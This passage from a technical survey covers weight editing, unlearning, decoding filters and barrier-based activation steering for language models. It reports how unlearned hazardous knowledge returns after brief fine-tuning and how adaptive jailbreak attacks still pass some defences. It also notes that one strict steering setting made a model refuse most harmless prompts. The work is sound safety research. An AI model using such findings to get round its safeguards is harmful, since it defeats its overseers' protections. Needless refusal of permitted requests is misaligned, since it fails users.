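After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The proof allows this drop because it covers only the keys in K₀, which the method estimates from about 100,000 Wikipedia facts.

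The proof also needs a null space, but Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that there usually isn't one. The preserved keys typically have at least a small component in every direction, so ΔK₀ = 0 only when Δ is zero. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions as empty when their eigenvalues in K₀K₀ᵀ are below 0.01. As a result, each edit slightly changes the preserved outputs, and these changes accumulate. Liu and colleagues found that the total change over 2,000 edits was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no such guarantee.

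If the guarantee fails, something else must explain AlphaEdit's good results. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) switched off the projection on Llama-3-8B and got almost the same scores, because only a few dozen directions had exceeded the cut-off. The weight on the ‖ΔP‖² term mattered far more, and the edited model collapsed when it was too low. A stricter cut-off protected neighbouring facts better, but many of the edits then failed.

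A small example shows why. Suppose the preserved key is (1, 0), the key of the fact to edit is (1, 0.1), and the output for the second key should rise by 1. Without the projection, the smallest change that achieves this is about (0.99, 0.10). The projection allows only the second weight to change, so an exact edit needs (0, 10). With the size penalty in the objective above, the optimum shrinks to (0, 0.099), which raises the output by only 0.01. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) makes the general point that the projection weakens an edit whose key overlaps with heavily used directions.

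Both groups propose repairs. Liu and colleagues keep the projection but restore MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old facts, and recompute the projection periodically to cover earlier edits. Yang and colleagues drop the projection and penalise changes to each weight according to how strongly the model's predictions depend on that weight. Their method scored 75.7% on neighbouring facts, against 73.3% for AlphaEdit in the same test.

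*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed most of the original scores and then tested larger numbers of edits. Performance held through 3,000 edits, the original paper's maximum, and degraded after about 5,000. Editing at large scale also damaged the models' refusal behaviour. AlphaEdit's objective does not protect refusals, since the keys it preserves come from encyclopedia facts.

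### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Knowledge editors replace one answer with another. Unlearning often has no replacement to offer, so its usual objective, as *BLUR* (2025) states it, is

minimise L_f(θ) + λL_r(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L_f falls as the model forgets the forget set, L_r rises as its behaviour on the retain set gets worse, and λ sets the balance between the two. With gradient ascent, L_f is the average log-probability of the forget set's text. L_r can be the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set or the KL penalty described earlier. With either choice of L_r, a large enough gain in forgetting can outweigh any amount of damage to behaviour on the retain set.

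Such gains are always available, because a log-probability has no lower limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use a simple classifier to show that the gradient for an example doesn't shrink once the model has forgotten it, so each further step moves the model about as far as before, to no purpose. On TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, gradient ascent without a retain penalty soon reduced the model's general performance to zero and its answers to gibberish.

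Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces the log-probability with

L_f = (2/β) E[log(1 + ρ^β)],

where ρ is the probability that the edited model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the original model's probability for it, and β is a positive constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update for each example multiplied by

2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β).

The factor equals 1 at the start, when ρ = 1, and falls as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, the factor is 0.18 when the answer has dropped to a tenth of its original probability. As β approaches zero, the factor stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

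Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. Combined with a loss on the retain set, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results on TOFU when the forget set held half the data or more. But its own loss is still lowest when the answer's probability is zero, so NPO slows the excessive suppression described earlier without setting a point where it should stop. NPO also doesn't constrain the model's behaviour outside the forget set unless the developer adds the loss on the retain set.

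In some simple models, gradient ascent approximates retraining. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) starts from a known result about linear classifiers. If a linear classifier is trained for long enough on separable data with the logistic loss, its weights point in the direction of a sum, Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1) and λᵢ is a nonnegative coefficient. One ascent step on an example subtracts a multiple of that example's term, and a step of the right size cancels the term.

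If the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, the other terms barely need adjusting, and the edited classifier points in almost the same direction as a retrained one. The theorem is weaker for two-layer networks, where it guarantees only that the edited network lies close to a point that nearly satisfies the optimality conditions for the retained data. Retraining also leads to such a point, but there may be several, so it may not be the same one.

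The proof assumes a single ascent step of carefully chosen size and examples that are nearly unrelated. It doesn't cover developers who take many steps without knowing the right total size. It also fits poorly when the examples are documents about one hazardous subject, because these share much of their vocabulary and many of their facts.

### Limits on internal activations and on retain loss

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the weights but defines its goal in terms of activations. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU as disrupting the model's activations on forget-set text while keeping its activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model. The retain-set term discourages changes to activations without fixing any of them exactly.

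Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, turn the retain penalty into a stated budget. Their problem is

minimise L_f(θ) subject to L_r(θ) ≤ ε,

where ε is the original model's retain loss plus a chosen percentage. Compared with the general form of a least-change intervention, the roles are reversed. Closeness to the original is the constraint, and forgetting is what the algorithm pushes as far as it can.

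The algorithm alternates between two updates, which is why the paper calls it primal-dual. It first changes the weights to lower L_f + λ(L_r − ε), and then adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(L_r − ε)),

where η is a step size. Suppose the original retain loss is 2.0 and the budget allows 10% more, so ε = 2.2. If the loss reaches 2.5 and η = 0.1, then λ rises by 0.03 and the next weight update pays more attention to the retain set. If the loss is back at 2.0, λ falls by 0.02, or to zero if it was already smaller than that. The developer chooses a tolerable loss instead of guessing a value for λ.

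When both losses are convex and some model stays strictly within the budget, solving for the best multiplier also solves the original problem. The second condition always holds because the original model is within the budget. But a neural network's losses are not convex in its weights, and Entesari and colleagues concede that the guarantee may not strictly hold.

A separate problem is that their forgetting loss pushes the model towards giving every token in the vocabulary the same next-token probability on the forget set. A model that had never seen a fictitious author's biography would still answer questions about the author in fluent English, and might well name a plausible city. Uniform probabilities therefore erase the answer but move the model away from the retrained reference.

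### The Gauss-Newton step

McKinney and colleagues build the restraint on the retain set into the direction of each step. Their method, K-FADE, uses the fact that for a small weight change δ, the average KL divergence on the retain set is approximately ½ δᵀGδ. The matrix G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, records how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each combination of weights. The best small step then solves

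maximise L_F(θ + δ) subject to δᵀGδ ≤ ε²,

where L_F is now a quantity that rises as the model forgets, and ε sets the size of the step. For small steps the solution is proportional to G⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of L_F. It holds the estimated change in retain-set behaviour below a limit at each step, and the weights may move further in directions that hardly affect that behaviour.

Suppose G = diag(4, 1), g = (1, 1) and the limit is δᵀGδ = 1. Plain gradient ascent changes both weights by 0.45 and raises the forgetting objective by 0.89. The Gauss-Newton step changes them by 0.22 and 0.89 and raises the objective by 1.12, with the same estimated disturbance.

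The matrix G has one row and one column for every weight, so it is too large to store for a language model. K-FADE approximates it layer by layer with two much smaller matrices. One is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the layer's input, which is the same kind of matrix as ROME's C. The other describes how sensitive the predictions are to the layer's output. Because G is often nearly impossible to invert, the method also adds a small multiple of the ordinary squared weight distance. Both changes make the guarantee approximate, and it applies to one small step at a time.

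McKinney and colleagues tested eight such steps on Zephyr-7b-β with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They compared K-FADE with RMU and with ELM, which steers the model towards harmless, coherent answers on the forget set. MMLU tests general knowledge. The last column gives the average per-token KL divergence from the original model on 30,000 everyday instructions.

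| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

All three methods lowered the hazardous scores to similar levels, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. On average, K-FADE changed ordinary answers about half as much as RMU, a difference that would not have shown up in the MMLU scores. But both K-FADE and RMU produced gibberish on a small group of prompts, often about viruses or hacking.

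K-FADE also came close to retraining on one statistical test. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value from a test comparing the edited model with one retrained without the chosen authors, so a value near 1 means that the test found no difference. On the task of forgetting 10% of the authors, a single K-FADE step scored 0.85, while SimNPO, a simpler relative of NPO, scored 0.02. But the test compares only how strongly each model favours the correct answer over similar wrong ones, so two models can score alike and still write very different text. Asked for one author's genre, the retrained model answered "horror", while the K-FADE model repeated the author's first name.

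Further training undid the edit. The researchers trained the edited Zephyr models for 200 steps on three kinds of text: Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers and a small part of the forget set. Nearly all of the lost WMDP biology score returned. Wikipedia text alone restored the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia training best, but training on the biology papers undid its edit too. The researchers had no comparison model that had never learned the material, but recovery after 200 steps on harmless text strongly suggests that the edits suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. McKinney and colleagues state that the method doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.

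A company that sells fine-tuning but never gives customers the weights can also reapply the edit after each round of fine-tuning to suppress the capability again. It stores the difference between the unlearned and original weights and adds this difference to the fine-tuned model, which takes little compute. The stored K-FADE update lowered the WMDP biology score again, even in a model trained on part of the forget set, and it worked better than stored updates from RMU or ELM.

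### Keeping outputs away from forbidden concepts

The methods described so far need a collection of the text to be forgotten. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche instead start from lists of words or concepts and compare three ways of choosing a small weight change δ.

Their first formulation, "towards safer regions", is the search for refusals under a size cap described earlier:

minimise −log Σ p_k(x; θ + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

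where x is a harmful prompt and the sum runs over the probabilities of tokens that belong to phrases such as "I cannot". The second, "away from risky regions", has the same cap but looks at the worst prompt:

maximise, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the minimum over x of −log Σ p_k(x; θ + δ),

where the sum now runs over tokens associated with harmful compliance. The third, the "point-wise" formulation, is a least-change intervention in the strict sense:

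minimise ‖δ‖² subject to ‖o(x; θ + δ) − cᵢ‖ ≥ ε for every i,

where o is a layer's output for the prompt and the vectors cᵢ represent forbidden concepts.

For one concept the third problem has a closed solution. Let h be the input to the weight matrix, and r = Wh − c the gap between its output and the forbidden vector. If the gap is already at least ε long, nothing needs to change. Otherwise the shortest way out is straight away from c, so the output has to move by (ε − ‖r‖) r/‖r‖. The smallest matrix change that produces this movement for the input h is

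δ = [(ε − ‖r‖)/‖h‖²] (r/‖r‖) hᵀ.

This is a rank-one edit like ROME's, but without the matrix C, so it doesn't limit changes along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. For another prompt with input h′, the output moves h·h′/‖h‖² times as much as it does for h, so the effect depends on how similar the two inputs are. The edit gives no protection against a harmful prompt whose input is at right angles to h.

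With several concepts, the algorithm repeatedly picks the nearest forbidden vector and moves part of the way out of its zone. It may never finish. Suppose the output is a single number, the forbidden values are 0 and 1.5, and ε = 1. The allowed outputs are then at most −1 or at least 2.5. Starting from 0.7, a full step away from 0 leads to 1, which is too close to 1.5. A full step away from 1.5 leads to 0.5, which is too close to 0, and the next step returns to 1. Partial steps also stay between 0.5 and 1. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so there are more directions in which to leave the forbidden zones, but the proof of minimality covers only a single concept.

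In the experiments, the first two formulations barely improved on the unprotected model. The point-wise edit did much better on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and, for comparison, the better result from two rival defences, SmoothLLM and Self-Reminder.

| Model | No defence | Point-wise edit | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
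| Mistral 7B | 30.0 | 5.88 | 18.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 22.0 | 2.5 | 8.2 |

On the researchers' own list of forbidden words, attack success fell from 60.5% to 5.5% on Llama and from 90% to 36.5% on Mistral. A version of Self-Reminder, which only adds a warning to the prompt, cut the rate on Llama to 2% on the same list. The list includes words such as "justice", "penalty" and "sentence", which a model needs to answer ordinary questions about law, but the paper reports no test of the edited models' general abilities.

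The measure of success is also narrow, because an attack counts only if the model produces the exact target word or sentence. A harmful answer worded differently would count as a successful defence. In a separate count, the edited Llama model refused every time, but Mistral refused in only 26.7% of cases, fewer than with SmoothLLM. A large share of Mistral's answers therefore contained neither the exact target nor a refusal, and these figures don't show whether those answers were harmful.

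For unlearning, Rezkellah and Dakhmouche measure how much the perplexity of forbidden text rises. On HarmBench, it rose from 10.08 to 13 for Llama. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so that probability fell from about 9.9% to 7.7%, and the model could still readily produce the text. The paper reports no relearning test and no comparison with a model never trained on the text, so it gives no evidence that the edit removed anything.

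### The simplest model that fits the retained data

All of these methods start from the original model and try to stay near it in some respect. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, argue that this can be the wrong target. A model with more weights than it needs can fit the same data in many ways. The original model already fits the retained data, so a good fit there cannot distinguish it from a model that never saw the forget set. They define the goal as the simplest model among those that fit the retained data best:

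minimise R(θ) subject to θ minimising the loss on the retain set,

where R measures complexity, for example by the norm of the weights. The original model doesn't appear in this definition at all.

A linear model with weights (1, 1) outputs 1 for both the input (1, 0), which it should retain, and the input (0, 1), which it should forget. Three reasonable instructions for this edit give three different models.

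| Instruction | New weights | Distance from original | Output for the forgotten input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fits the retained point | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest change that also caps the forgotten output at 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest weights that fit the retained point | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The first instruction changes nothing, because the model already satisfies it. The second lowers the output but leaves half of what the model learned from the forgotten point. Only the third gives the weights that training from (0, 0) on the retained point alone would produce, and it requires the largest change.

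A cap of 0 would also have given (1, 0), but the right cap depends on what the retained data imply. Suppose the input to forget is (1, 1), with output 2. The smallest weights that fit the retained point are still (1, 0), and they give this input an output of 1, so a model can produce that output without training on the forgotten input. A cap of 0 would give (1, −1), which pushes the output below the 1 implied by the retained point.

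Block and colleagues also prove that gradient ascent fails completely in this setting. If the model fits every training point exactly and the loss is at its minimum there, the gradient is zero on both the forget set and the retain set, so ascent has no direction to follow. This is compatible with the result of Melamed and colleagues, because the logistic loss keeps falling as a classifier grows more confident and never reaches its minimum, so the gradient is never zero.

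Their own method uses the gradients of the model's outputs instead of the loss. It allows only changes orthogonal to the output gradients of the retained examples, which keeps the retained outputs fixed to first order. Among those changes, it chooses the one that makes the model simplest, as measured by the norm of its weights. In the two-weight example, only the second weight may move, and the norm is smallest when that weight reaches 0. AlphaEdit also allows only changes that preserve chosen outputs, but it keeps the change as small as possible, while the minimum-norm method removes whatever the retained data don't require.

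The paper proves that the method finds the exact solution for linear models and, with a suitable extra penalty on the change, for networks built from linear layers. For two-layer nonlinear networks, the paper proves that the resulting network still fits the retained data and has no more active units than there are retained examples.

These theorems don't cover language models, which don't fit their training text exactly because the same words can continue in many ways. Liu and colleagues also found that the retained inputs to a linear layer typically use every direction, which leaves no spare directions to clear. Choosing the simplest model is also partly a convention. Training on the retained point from (0, 0.3) would end at (1, 0.3), which is equally a model trained without the forgotten input.

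The approach did better than the other methods in small networks. Block and colleagues trained a network on points from a sine curve and poisoned points at a constant height of 1.5, then used each method to unlearn the poisoned points. After 100 passes through the data, the largest error against the true curve was typically 1.07 for their algorithm, 1.85 for further training on the good points alone and 27.7 for gradient ascent. Further training tended to leave the network near the poisoned solution, which already fitted the good points. Gradient ascent kept moving the network away from that solution, and the error was about 1,700 after 1,000 passes.

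## Proofs about filtering outputs and controlling decoding

A filter constrains a model's output without changing its weights. It can suppress a capability without removing it, so anyone who runs the model without the filter gets the original behaviour back. With a filter, however, the least-change problem has an exact solution for any language model and any yes-or-no test of safety. Sampling from that solution is hard because a language model generates text one token at a time, and a safety test may need the finished text.

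### The closest safe distribution

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to a complete output y. Let S be the set of outputs that pass the safety test, and let Z = p(S) be the probability of passing, which must be above zero. The task is to find the distribution q that puts all its probability on S and minimises

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)].

The solution is the original distribution conditioned on safety, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove:

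g(y) = p(y)/Z if y is in S, and 0 otherwise.

The proof is short. Every output that q can produce lies in S, where p(y) = Z g(y). Substituting this into the divergence gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖g) − log Z.

The last term is the same for every q, and KL(q‖g) is zero when q = g and positive otherwise. So g is the only minimum, and its KL divergence from the original model is −log Z. With natural logarithms, this is 0.105 for a model whose outputs are safe 90% of the time and 4.6 for one whose outputs are safe 1% of the time.

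Conditioning also keeps the relative probabilities of safe outputs. If the model is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first grown in South America as to write that they were first grown in Africa, and both sentences pass the test, the ratio is still 100 afterwards. *AdapTrack*, a 2025 paper on constrained decoding, aims for this property.

The choice of distance matters here too. Suppose a model gives a helpful answer with probability 0.85, a refusal with probability 0.05 and an unsafe answer with probability 0.10. Conditioning on safe answers raises the first two probabilities to 0.944 and 0.056. A filter that replaces each unsafe answer with a refusal makes them 0.85 and 0.15. Both methods shift a total probability of 0.10, the minimum for any safe distribution, but conditioning has a smaller KL divergence from the original model (0.105, compared with 0.165 for the filter).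 A developer may still prefer the filter, because a request that often draws unsafe answers may not be worth another attempt.

### Rejection sampling

Sampling from g needs no knowledge of Z. The filter draws a complete output from the model, returns it if it is safe, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The probability that the first safe output is y is

p(y) + (1 − Z)p(y) + (1 − Z)²p(y) + … = p(y)/Z,

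which is exactly g(y). The average number of draws is 1/Z, so the KL cost, −log Z, is also the logarithm of the average number of draws.

For a model that is safe 99% of the time, this means 1.01 draws per answer. The method becomes slow when safe outputs are rare, for example after an adversarial prompt that makes nearly every answer harmful. Kim and colleagues measured how often models met two demanding conditions unrelated to safety. When Gemma-2B generated 30 tokens of free text, 0.23% of samples, or one in 435, contained the string "amazing". When a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories continued a gloomy opening, 0.5% of samples, or one in 200, had a clearly happy ending.

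GUARD first trains a second model to imitate g and then applies rejection sampling to that model. This raised the acceptance rates to 41.6% and 30.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero, so the trained model can still produce outputs that fail the test, but rejection sampling blocks every one of them.

The output now follows the second model conditioned on safety, which may differ from g. If a is the second model and g′ is its conditioned version, then

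KL(g‖a) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate of a).

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so bringing a closer to g tightens the limit on the distortion and the wasted draws. A high acceptance rate alone does not show that the distortion is small. Prompting Gemma to include "amazing" also raised the rate, but the word then tended to appear near the start and the texts became more alike.

### Blocking unsafe tokens one at a time

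Many systems avoid wasted drafts by masking, which means setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero at each step and rescaling the rest. This enforces the rule but produces a different distribution from g.

Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability. An unsafe token follows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Safe outputs that begin with A have a total probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and those that begin with B have 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Among safe outputs, the probability of A is therefore 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. Masking changes only the second token, because A and B both have safe continuations, so A keeps its probability of 0.5, five times its probability among safe outputs.

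*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example from grammar. A model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and a string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0. The rule allows 17 strings, so 00000 should appear in one of every 17 samples on average. With masking it appears in half of all samples, because the model still writes 0 first half the time and 00000 is the only allowed string that starts with 0.

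Each masking step makes the smallest possible change to the next-token distribution at that point, but the steps together don't make the smallest overall change. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the KL divergence of each step as log(1/α), where α is the total probability of the allowed tokens. In the example, this is 2.30 after A and 0.105 after B. Masking reaches A and B equally often, so its average KL divergence is 1.20. Conditioning has a KL divergence of only log 2 = 0.69. It shifts the first token towards B, which adds 0.37 but reduces the average at the second token to 0.33.

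The exact correction uses the probability that a partial text will end in an acceptable output. Call this h(x) for a partial text x. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the conditioned model's next-token probability is

p(v | x) × h(xv)/h(x),

where xv is the text with the token v added. In the example, h is 0.5 at the start, 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, so the probability of A becomes 0.5 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.1. Masking amounts to replacing h with 1 whenever any safe continuation exists, however unlikely it is.

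Kim and colleagues prove that there is no fast way to compute h for every model and every test unless P = NP. Their proof uses a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a test that accepts only correct solutions. Solutions are quick to check, but a model that followed the conditioned distribution token by token would give zero probability to every unsolvable puzzle, so anyone could tell from its probabilities whether a puzzle had a solution without finding one. This is a worst case, and simple rules such as a fixed format are much easier.

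### Soundness and transparency

Computer scientists set standards for such filters before language models existed, in a field called run-time enforcement. There, a monitor watches a program's actions and intervenes before the program breaks a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. His monitors could only halt the program, according to *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), which limits them to rules whose violation shows up at a definite step. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studied monitors that can also suppress an action or insert a new one. For text, the equivalents of halting, suppressing and inserting would be ending the answer, dropping a token and adding a warning.

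This work produced two standards. Soundness means bad outputs never pass, and transparency means good outputs pass unchanged. A monitor that blocks everything is sound, so *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) calls soundness alone a weak criterion.

Rejection sampling and masking both meet the two standards. Suppose the masking filter lets the model draw each token and redraws it only if it is forbidden. Under either method, safe drafts pass unchanged and no unsafe draft gets through. But when an unsafe draft begins with A, masking keeps the A and replaces the second token, whereas rejection sampling starts again and usually ends up with B. As the 2018 paper on suppressions reports, Bielova and co-workers had already noted that the two standards don't specify how far a monitor should change a bad execution. For a language model, KL divergence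 provides the missing criterion.

Later definitions are stricter. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) requires a monitored program to match the original in the choices open to it at each step, as well as in the sequences of actions it can produce. The 2022 paper adds "eventual transparency", which requires a monitor that has corrected a violation to stop interfering once the program's remaining behaviour satisfies the rule. Neither condition covers the probabilities of the program's choices, which masking distorts.

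### Sequential Monte Carlo and lookahead

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the bias of masking without discarding whole drafts. It writes several partial texts, called particles, in parallel. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe three operations at each step:

1. Draw the next token of every particle from a proposal distribution, such as the masked model.
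2. Give each particle a weight that compares its probability under the target with its probability under the proposal.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that some are copied and others dropped.

With a masked proposal and the simplest target, the weight is the allowed probability α. In the example, about 500 of 1,000 particles begin with A. After the second token, those have weight 0.1 and the others have weight 0.9. Resampling then gives A the correct share, 50/(50 + 450) = 0.1.

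A small number of particles corrects only part of the error. With one particle, there is no other to weigh it against, so A keeps its probability of 0.5. With two, both begin with A a quarter of the time, and exactly one does half the time, in which case A's share is 0.1. A's average share is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the general estimate as "consistent (but biased)", meaning it approaches the right answer only as the number of particles grows.

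A better proposal reduces the number of particles needed. Dang and colleagues first tighten the mask to forbid any token after which the text can't reach a valid ending within the length limit. An ordinary mask lets a model keep opening brackets in JSON, a data format, until too few tokens remain to close them. To build the tighter mask, they represent the rule as a finite automaton, a diagram of states and permitted transitions, and work backwards from the valid endings to find which states can still reach one in time.

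Their second method also estimates how likely a valid ending is. It trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model with a fixed number of internal states, to imitate the language model. For the simpler model, the chance that a partial text will satisfy the automaton can be calculated exactly, and this serves as an estimate of h. A poor estimate increases the number of particles needed, but sequential Monte Carlo still converges to the correct distribution as that number grows, because the weights account for the proposal.

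The researchers tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by having it write function calls in a required format. With ordinary masking and 16 particles, 95.4% of outputs met the format, compared with 100% with either new method. The share of correct calls rose from 69.7% with ordinary masking to 71.6% with the largest hidden Markov model. On database queries, the probabilistic method did worse than masking when both used one particle (56.2% against 59.8%) and better when both used eight (69.1% against 67.2%). Ordinary masking slowed generation by 8% and the tighter mask by 10%, while the hidden Markov models made it 3 to 10 times slower.

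These guarantees need a rule that an automaton can express exactly, such as a list of banned strings, rather than a judgment like "this text is toxic". *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) applies learned lookahead to both kinds of condition. On logical rules, methods based on hidden Markov models satisfied the rule every time, compared with 47.0% to 98.8% for earlier methods. The paper treats toxicity as a soft attribute, to be reduced rather than ruled out. It also reports that some detoxification methods produced unusually predictable text with little variety, a sign that they had collapsed onto a few safe continuations.

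### Barrier functions for text

Barrier methods replace the yes-or-no test with a numerical safety margin and act on activations during generation. Let b(h) be the margin, where h now stands for an activation. The safe set contains every activation with b(h) ≥ 0. A filter could wait until the margin turns negative, but barrier functions can also limit how fast it shrinks. In the discrete form that Wabersich and colleagues use for machines, the condition is

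b(next) ≥ (1 − s) b(now),

with s between 0 and 1. If the margin is 1 and s = 0.2, it may fall to 0.8 at the next step and 0.64 at the one after. It can approach zero but never cross it. With s = 1 the filter requires only that the next margin isn't negative, so it intervenes later and more abruptly.

The version for smooth motion limits the rate of change instead. If u is the movement of the activation, the condition is

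∇b(h)·u + αb(h) ≥ 0,

where ∇b is the direction in which the margin rises fastest and α sets how strict the rule is. This is a linear inequality in u. The smallest correction to the model's own movement u₀ is therefore the half-space projection again:

u = u₀ + [max(0, −αb(h) − ∇b(h)·u₀)/‖∇b(h)‖²] ∇b(h).

The formula is exact when the margin and the law of motion are known. For a language model, neither is known, so the designer has to learn the margin from examples and approximate the law of motion.

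### BarrierSteer

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train small neural networks as barriers. They collect answers to harmful prompts, use a classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe, and record the model's activations at layer 20. Every token in an unsafe answer gets the unsafe label, even if only one sentence is harmful. Training pushes all the barriers to be nonnegative on safe activations and at least one to be negative on unsafe ones.

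At each token, BarrierSteer evaluates the barriers and leaves the activation alone if none is negative. Otherwise it combines them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) log Σ exp(−κbₖ(h)).

This function is smooth and never exceeds the smallest barrier, so B(h) ≥ 0 implies that every condition holds. BarrierSteer then takes the difference between the current and previous activations as u₀, applies the formula above, and adds the corrected movement to the previous activation.

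BarrierSteer makes the smallest correction that satisfies its rule about how the activation moves, which can differ from the smallest correction that reaches the safe set. In one dimension, let b(h) = 1 − h, so that activations up to 1 are safe, and suppose the activation moves from 0.8 to 1.5. With α = 0.01, the rule requires the new activation to be at least 0.005 below the previous one, so BarrierSteer corrects it to 0.795. Moving it to 1, the nearest safe activation, would have been a smaller change. If the previous activation had been 1.4, the corrected activation would have been 1.395, which is still unsafe.

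The paper's theorem assumes that the barriers are smooth and that the difference between two successive activations describes the local motion well. Under these assumptions, an activation inside the combined safe set stays there, and each update multiplies the violation of an activation outside it by at most e^−α. At α = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, this guarantees a reduction of only about 1% per update. The theorem applies to activations, and Tran and colleagues state that it gives no strict worst-case guarantee for the text. It also depends on the learned barriers capturing what people mean by safe.

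The experiments show much larger effects than the theorem guarantees. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer. "Known attacks" is the average over nine attack methods that also supplied training data, though the harmful requests in the test were new. The adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model, was not used in training. The last two columns give the refusal rate on harmless prompts and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

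| Model | Known attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The gap between the first two columns shows how much the guarantee depends on the barrier. On Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped every known attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded about half the time, and this rate varied widely between runs. The same classifier labelled the training answers and judged the test answers, so harmful text it misses would count as safe in both.

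Qwen lost about half its accuracy on mathematics. Three other steering methods caused a similar loss, and reducing α to a tenth of its usual value didn't prevent it, which suggests a cause other than the strictness of the rule. Raising α to 1 on the same model cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.7%, but the model then refused 76.9% of harmless prompts. Its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, also fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

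The researchers trained a separate neural network barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm on Qwen, where 22.8% of the original answers were harmful. Using one barrier at a time lowered this to 4.7% on average, and combining all 14 lowered it to 0.9%. The shape of the barrier also made a difference, since combining linear probes instead lowered it only to 2.9%. The closed formula added 2.4 milliseconds to each steered token, while an earlier method that searches for the correction by gradient descent added 140 to 191 milliseconds.

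### The barrier Lyapunov filter

An ordinary barrier allows the margin to shrink almost to zero, where a small error in the classifier could make an unsafe output look safe. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, require a minimum clearance as well. Let m be the toxicity threshold minus the current toxicity score, ε the clearance that the filter must never breach, and m* a higher level that it should restore. The filter uses a penalty that grows without limit as m falls towards ε:

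V(m) = log[m/(m − ε)].

It requires V to fall towards V(m*) at a set rate β whenever m is below m*. With ε = 0.1, m* = 0.3 and β = 2, a margin of 0.2 must grow at a rate of at least 0.12. A margin of 0.3 may stay constant, and a margin of 0.4 may shrink at a rate of up to 0.28.

The paper treats the passage through a transformer's layers as continuous motion. The filter changes the first token's vector, but the classifier uses the last token's. A correction therefore affects how fast the margin changes before it affects the margin itself, and the filter has to constrain that speed. This constraint is again a linear inequality on the correction, so the smallest correction that satisfies it has the same closed form as before.

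Singh and colleagues prove that the margin never falls below its starting value or m*, whichever is lower. At the start, the margin must exceed ε and not be shrinking too fast. The classifier must be smooth, and the first token must retain some influence over the score. The proof also assumes that the filter can make corrections of any size and applies them continuously. The guarantee holds only while the activations stay in a region where these conditions have been verified.

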